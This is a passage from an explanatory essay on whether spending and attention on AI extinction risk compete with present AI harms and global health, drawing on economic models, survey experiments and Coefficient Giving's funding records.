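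How long they should continue depends on η, the same measure of risk aversion that Weitzman used.

| η | Years of using AI | Income at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times higher | 4% |

When η is 2, an extra dollar quickly loses value as people get richer, so they soon have little reason to risk their lives for more growth. Jones found that people should accept much larger risks if AI also makes them live longer, because extra years of life stay valuable even as people get richer. According to Stanford GSB (2024), he cautioned that his results were neither predictions nor recommendations.

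Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, building it raises their life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe is above 97%. In many of his cases, though, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when safety work may be most useful.

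A government considering a one-year delay to superintelligence can compare the deaths that AI would have prevented during that year with how much the delay would reduce extinction risk.

| Deaths AI would prevent in a year | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| 60 million (all deaths) | 0.73 percentage points |

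If the chance of extinction is 10% and a year's delay removes a tenth of it, the delay saves lives on balance even if AI would have ended all deaths. If the chance is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, a year's delay that eliminated the risk would be worth it in the first two rows but not in the last.

The 1,400-year lives in the last row are very hard to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts predicted that rapid progress could prevent more than a million deaths from diseases that people cannot now eradicate and add ten years to life expectancy. Those benefits would be enormous, but far smaller than 1,400-year lives. Bostrom's 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure, much as the astronomical estimates of the value of preventing extinction come from assuming a very long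 future. If superintelligence added ten years instead, building it would raise life expectancy only if the chance of catastrophe were below 20%.

Counting only people alive now also makes delay look worse. Someone who cares about future generations would accept many years of delay for a small reduction in extinction risk. Some medical advances may not need superintelligence. If so, a government could restrict the most dangerous systems while researchers kept using safer ones to develop drugs.

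New medicines save only the people who receive them. Malaria medicine and bed nets are already cheap, yet hundreds of thousands of people still die of malaria each year. Faster AI progress might produce a better vaccine, but somebody would still have to pay for it and get it to the children who need it.

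## Whether the two kinds of spending compete

Some critics think that worry about AI catastrophes takes money and attention away from people who are suffering now. Comparing $1 billion for AI safety with $1 billion for bed nets assumes that the same funder could pay for either. If the money comes from different places, or if both budgets are growing, more spending on one may take little from the other.

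### Two meanings of present harm

People who contrast AI catastrophes with "present harms" may mean deaths from unrelated causes, such as malaria, or harms that AI itself causes now. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, and the linguist Emily Bender list many harms of the second kind, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. AI can also help people commit fraud, give unsafe medical advice and worsen users' mental health.

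Few of the harms AI causes now show up in a death toll. A wrongful arrest costs somebody their freedom and perhaps a job, but rarely their life, and fraud is easier to measure in money. Unsafe advice and damage to mental health can kill, but the death certificate will record a suicide or an overdose without mentioning the chatbot. There is no established yearly count of deaths caused by AI like WHO's count for malaria. Measuring DALYs instead of deaths would include depression but still miss the wrongful arrest. A table of expected deaths therefore makes AI's current harms look negligible, mostly because it can't include them.

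Work on AI catastrophes competes with work on AI discrimination for many of the same regulators, researchers and journalists, but it competes with malaria programmes mainly for money.

### The distraction argument

In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Hanna and Bender similarly accuse corporate laboratories of doing research that misdirects "regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

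Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, wrote a Wired article titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, and its donors pay for much of the work on AI catastrophes. In March 2023, Gebru, Bender and Margaret Mitchell criticised an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

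Price, a philosopher, replies that governments can and should deal with both kinds of AI risk, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. This is a good answer to anyone who wants people to stop talking about extinction. But he accepts that money and time are limited, and leaves open how to divide them.

The distraction argument also rests on premises about cause and effect, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out and questions one by one. For example, investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. The paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it dealt only with systems that don't exist yet and played down current harms.

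### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction make people less worried about what AI is doing now. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- 3,000 Americans in February 2024
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024
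- 4,800 Americans in June 2024

The researchers assigned people to groups that read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a probability below 0.05.

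| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
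| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This drop did not appear in the larger third study. The margin of error there was about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of 0.4 points is unlikely, but one of 0.1 is still possible. Participants in every group of that study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

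This is good evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about deepfakes. It is much weaker evidence about budgets or laws. A participant can rate one danger highly without lowering their rating of the other, whereas a legislator who spends a week on one bill cannot spend it on another. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage and lobbying, and the participants were members of the public, who do not set budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

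Experts asked to prioritise AI risks don't all choose the distant ones. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each picked, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

### Where the money went

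Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is a good place to look for competition over money because it is a major funder of both AI safety and global health. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its total giving rose by more than half, to over $1 billion, an increase of at least $330 million. That is three times the extra money for technical AI safety, so the organisation could fund that extra work without cutting anything else.

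Coefficient's health budget grew far more in 2026. It had planned to give $175 million that year to programmes that GiveWell recommends, but in July it raised this to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). On 30 November it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). To spend this much, Coefficient has lowered its standard for health grants and will now pay up to about $100 to save a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit.

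AI is part of the reason for this generosity. Coefficient expects to have much more money for global health, but says that much of it depends on "extremely volatile assets". A forum post, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), takes this to mean shares in AI companies, which seems right. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

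Coefficient also thinks that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that fewer people would need health aid later. This is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. Someone who expects rapid AI progress may therefore give more to both malaria programmes and AI safety this year by giving less in later years.

Some AI safety spending could eventually help pay for bed nets. Coefficient sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and it now plans to give any shares it receives to a charity that buys nets. It wants to avoid a financial interest in companies affected by its policy work, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Nobody knows what the shares will be worth, and they will not produce cash for some time.

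At $5,000 per life, the $157 million that Coefficient spent on technical AI safety in 2025 could have saved about 31,000 people if it had gone to malaria nets. The money did not come out of an existing malaria grant, but once spent on AI safety it could not buy nets. Berger acknowledges that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions". A fall in the value of AI companies would also leave less money for both kinds of spending.

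Evidence from other donors is patchier. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a forum post, estimates that about 50% of the money moved by organisations that promote effective giving goes to global health and about 30% to reducing catastrophic risks, up from 20% in 2024. One cause's share can grow without another cause receiving less money. If total giving rose by half, as Coefficient's did, a cause whose share fell from 60% to 50% would still receive 25% more.

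*Historical EA funding data* (2025), another forum post, claimed that AI was crowding out grants for global health in 2025, though its author later added data that affected some of the conclusions. A commenter calculated that between 2022 and 2024 grants fell both for global health, by 9%, and for existential risk and the long-term future, by 13%. The commenter thought the 2025 data were too noisy to use.

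### Government budgets

The biggest cuts to global health came from governments. In January 2025 the United States froze much of its foreign aid, which had included about $15 billion a year for global health. That $15 billion is roughly 95 times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. Total aid from all countries fell by more than 20% that year, and health aid may be more than 25% below its 2024 level by 2030, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). There is no sign that governments made these cuts to pay for AI safety.

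Aid departments usually pay for malaria programmes, while science or security departments pay for AI testing. A finance ministry could move money from malaria programmes to AI testing, but it could also take the money from roads or defence. So an extra pound for AI safety is unlikely to come out of the malaria budget in particular.

Competition for political attention is more plausible, especially between different AI laws. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords has warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though its committee did not rule out a catastrophe. Researchers could test for this competition by comparing how much time legislatures and regulators gave to current harms before and after extinction became a popular subject. They would have to separate the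 effect of talk about extinction from the effect of AI products spreading at the same time.

### Dividing the money between worldviews

Coefficient divides its budget between several sets of moral and factual assumptions that all seem plausible, instead of ranking all its causes on one scale. This approach is called worldview diversification. Karnofsky set out the idea in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), while he was running the organisation. The current version, in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, has four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that gives weight to animals.

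The main argument is that some values can't be measured in a common unit. Improving conditions on farms may do far more good than health programmes if chickens matter even a little, but it does no good if they don't matter at all, and more data will not settle which is right. Open Philanthropy also argued in 2016 that people with different values would agree to divide a large fortune if they had to decide before knowing whose values its owner would share.

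A very large funder also has practical reasons to support several fields. The best projects in any field run out, so a funder that backs only one ends up paying for weak projects there while good ones elsewhere go unfunded. Staff who know several fields can move money quickly if the evidence changes. These reasons matter less for a small donor, and Coefficient thinks such a donor can sensibly choose one field.

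The argument about values is weaker for the choice between nets and AI safety than for the one between people and chickens. Nets and AI safety are both meant to save human lives, and on some forecasts AI safety saves more, even counting only people alive now. Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is and whether money can prevent it, which evidence could in principle answer. Coefficient includes such factual disagreements in its definition of a worldview, but they don't make lives impossible to compare.

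Fixed shares can also waste money. Suppose a funder gives the same amounts to nets and AI safety every year, and believes that AI safety always saves an expected life for $2,500. Nets save a life for $5,000 this year but will cost $10,000 per life next year, because other donors will have paid for the cheapest places. If the funder moved $1 million from AI safety to nets this year, and $1 million from nets to AI safety next year, each cause would get the same total over the two years, but nets would save 100 more lives.

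| | Lives saved by nets | Expected lives saved by AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Move $1 million to nets this year | +200 | −400 |
| Move $1 million to AI safety next year | −100 | +400 |
| Total | +100 | 0 |

The change saves 100 more people and is no worse by either worldview's standards, so a funder who insists on fixed yearly shares gives up those lives for no benefit. The shares also imply that a life saved by nets is worth twice as much this year as one saved by AI safety, and four times as much next year, although the funder's values have not changed. Coefficient avoids some of this waste by spending on health earlier, while lives are cheaper to save. But it has no formula for the shares and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

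A funder could instead back the worldview that seems most likely to be right. Coefficient points out that a charity can take this kind of risk more easily than an investor, since a failed grant doesn't bankrupt anybody. But if the funder chooses wrongly, all the money goes to the wrong place. The funder could also average the worldviews, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. That requires an exchange rate between them, and a worldview in which the stakes are astronomical can then dominate even if it is probably wrong. A third approach is to give each worldview its own budget and let the people managing the budgets lend to one another, as in the table. This would remove the waste, but somebody would still have to choose the starting shares.

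### Measures that help with both

Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Some critics of extinction talk agree. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* recommends concentrating on present concerns, partly because this would also counter longer-term dangers.

Better-protected computer networks and outside testing of AI models can both reduce present harms and lower the risk of a future catastrophe. Testers can check whether a model discriminates or gives unsafe medical advice, and also whether it helps users make biological weapons. Rules that require companies to report accidents, or to pay for the harm their systems cause, would also apply to small harms now and give companies a reason to avoid larger ones later.

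A few measures connect AI risk with global health. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that Coefficient offered $10 million to $30 million in 2026 for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The money is for research, policy and putting policies into practice, and is not meant for building new AI health tools. Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026) reports $1 billion from the foundation for AI in health, farming and teaching. That money is for AI tools, not for AI safety.

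Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction from AI have not kept the public engaged, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction might therefore win more support for regulation by also talking about harms that voters already see.

But the overlap is only partial. A ban on deepfake pornography would do almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover, and testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons will not help someone the police arrest because facial recognition software misidentified them. A regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide how many to assign to each kind of harm.
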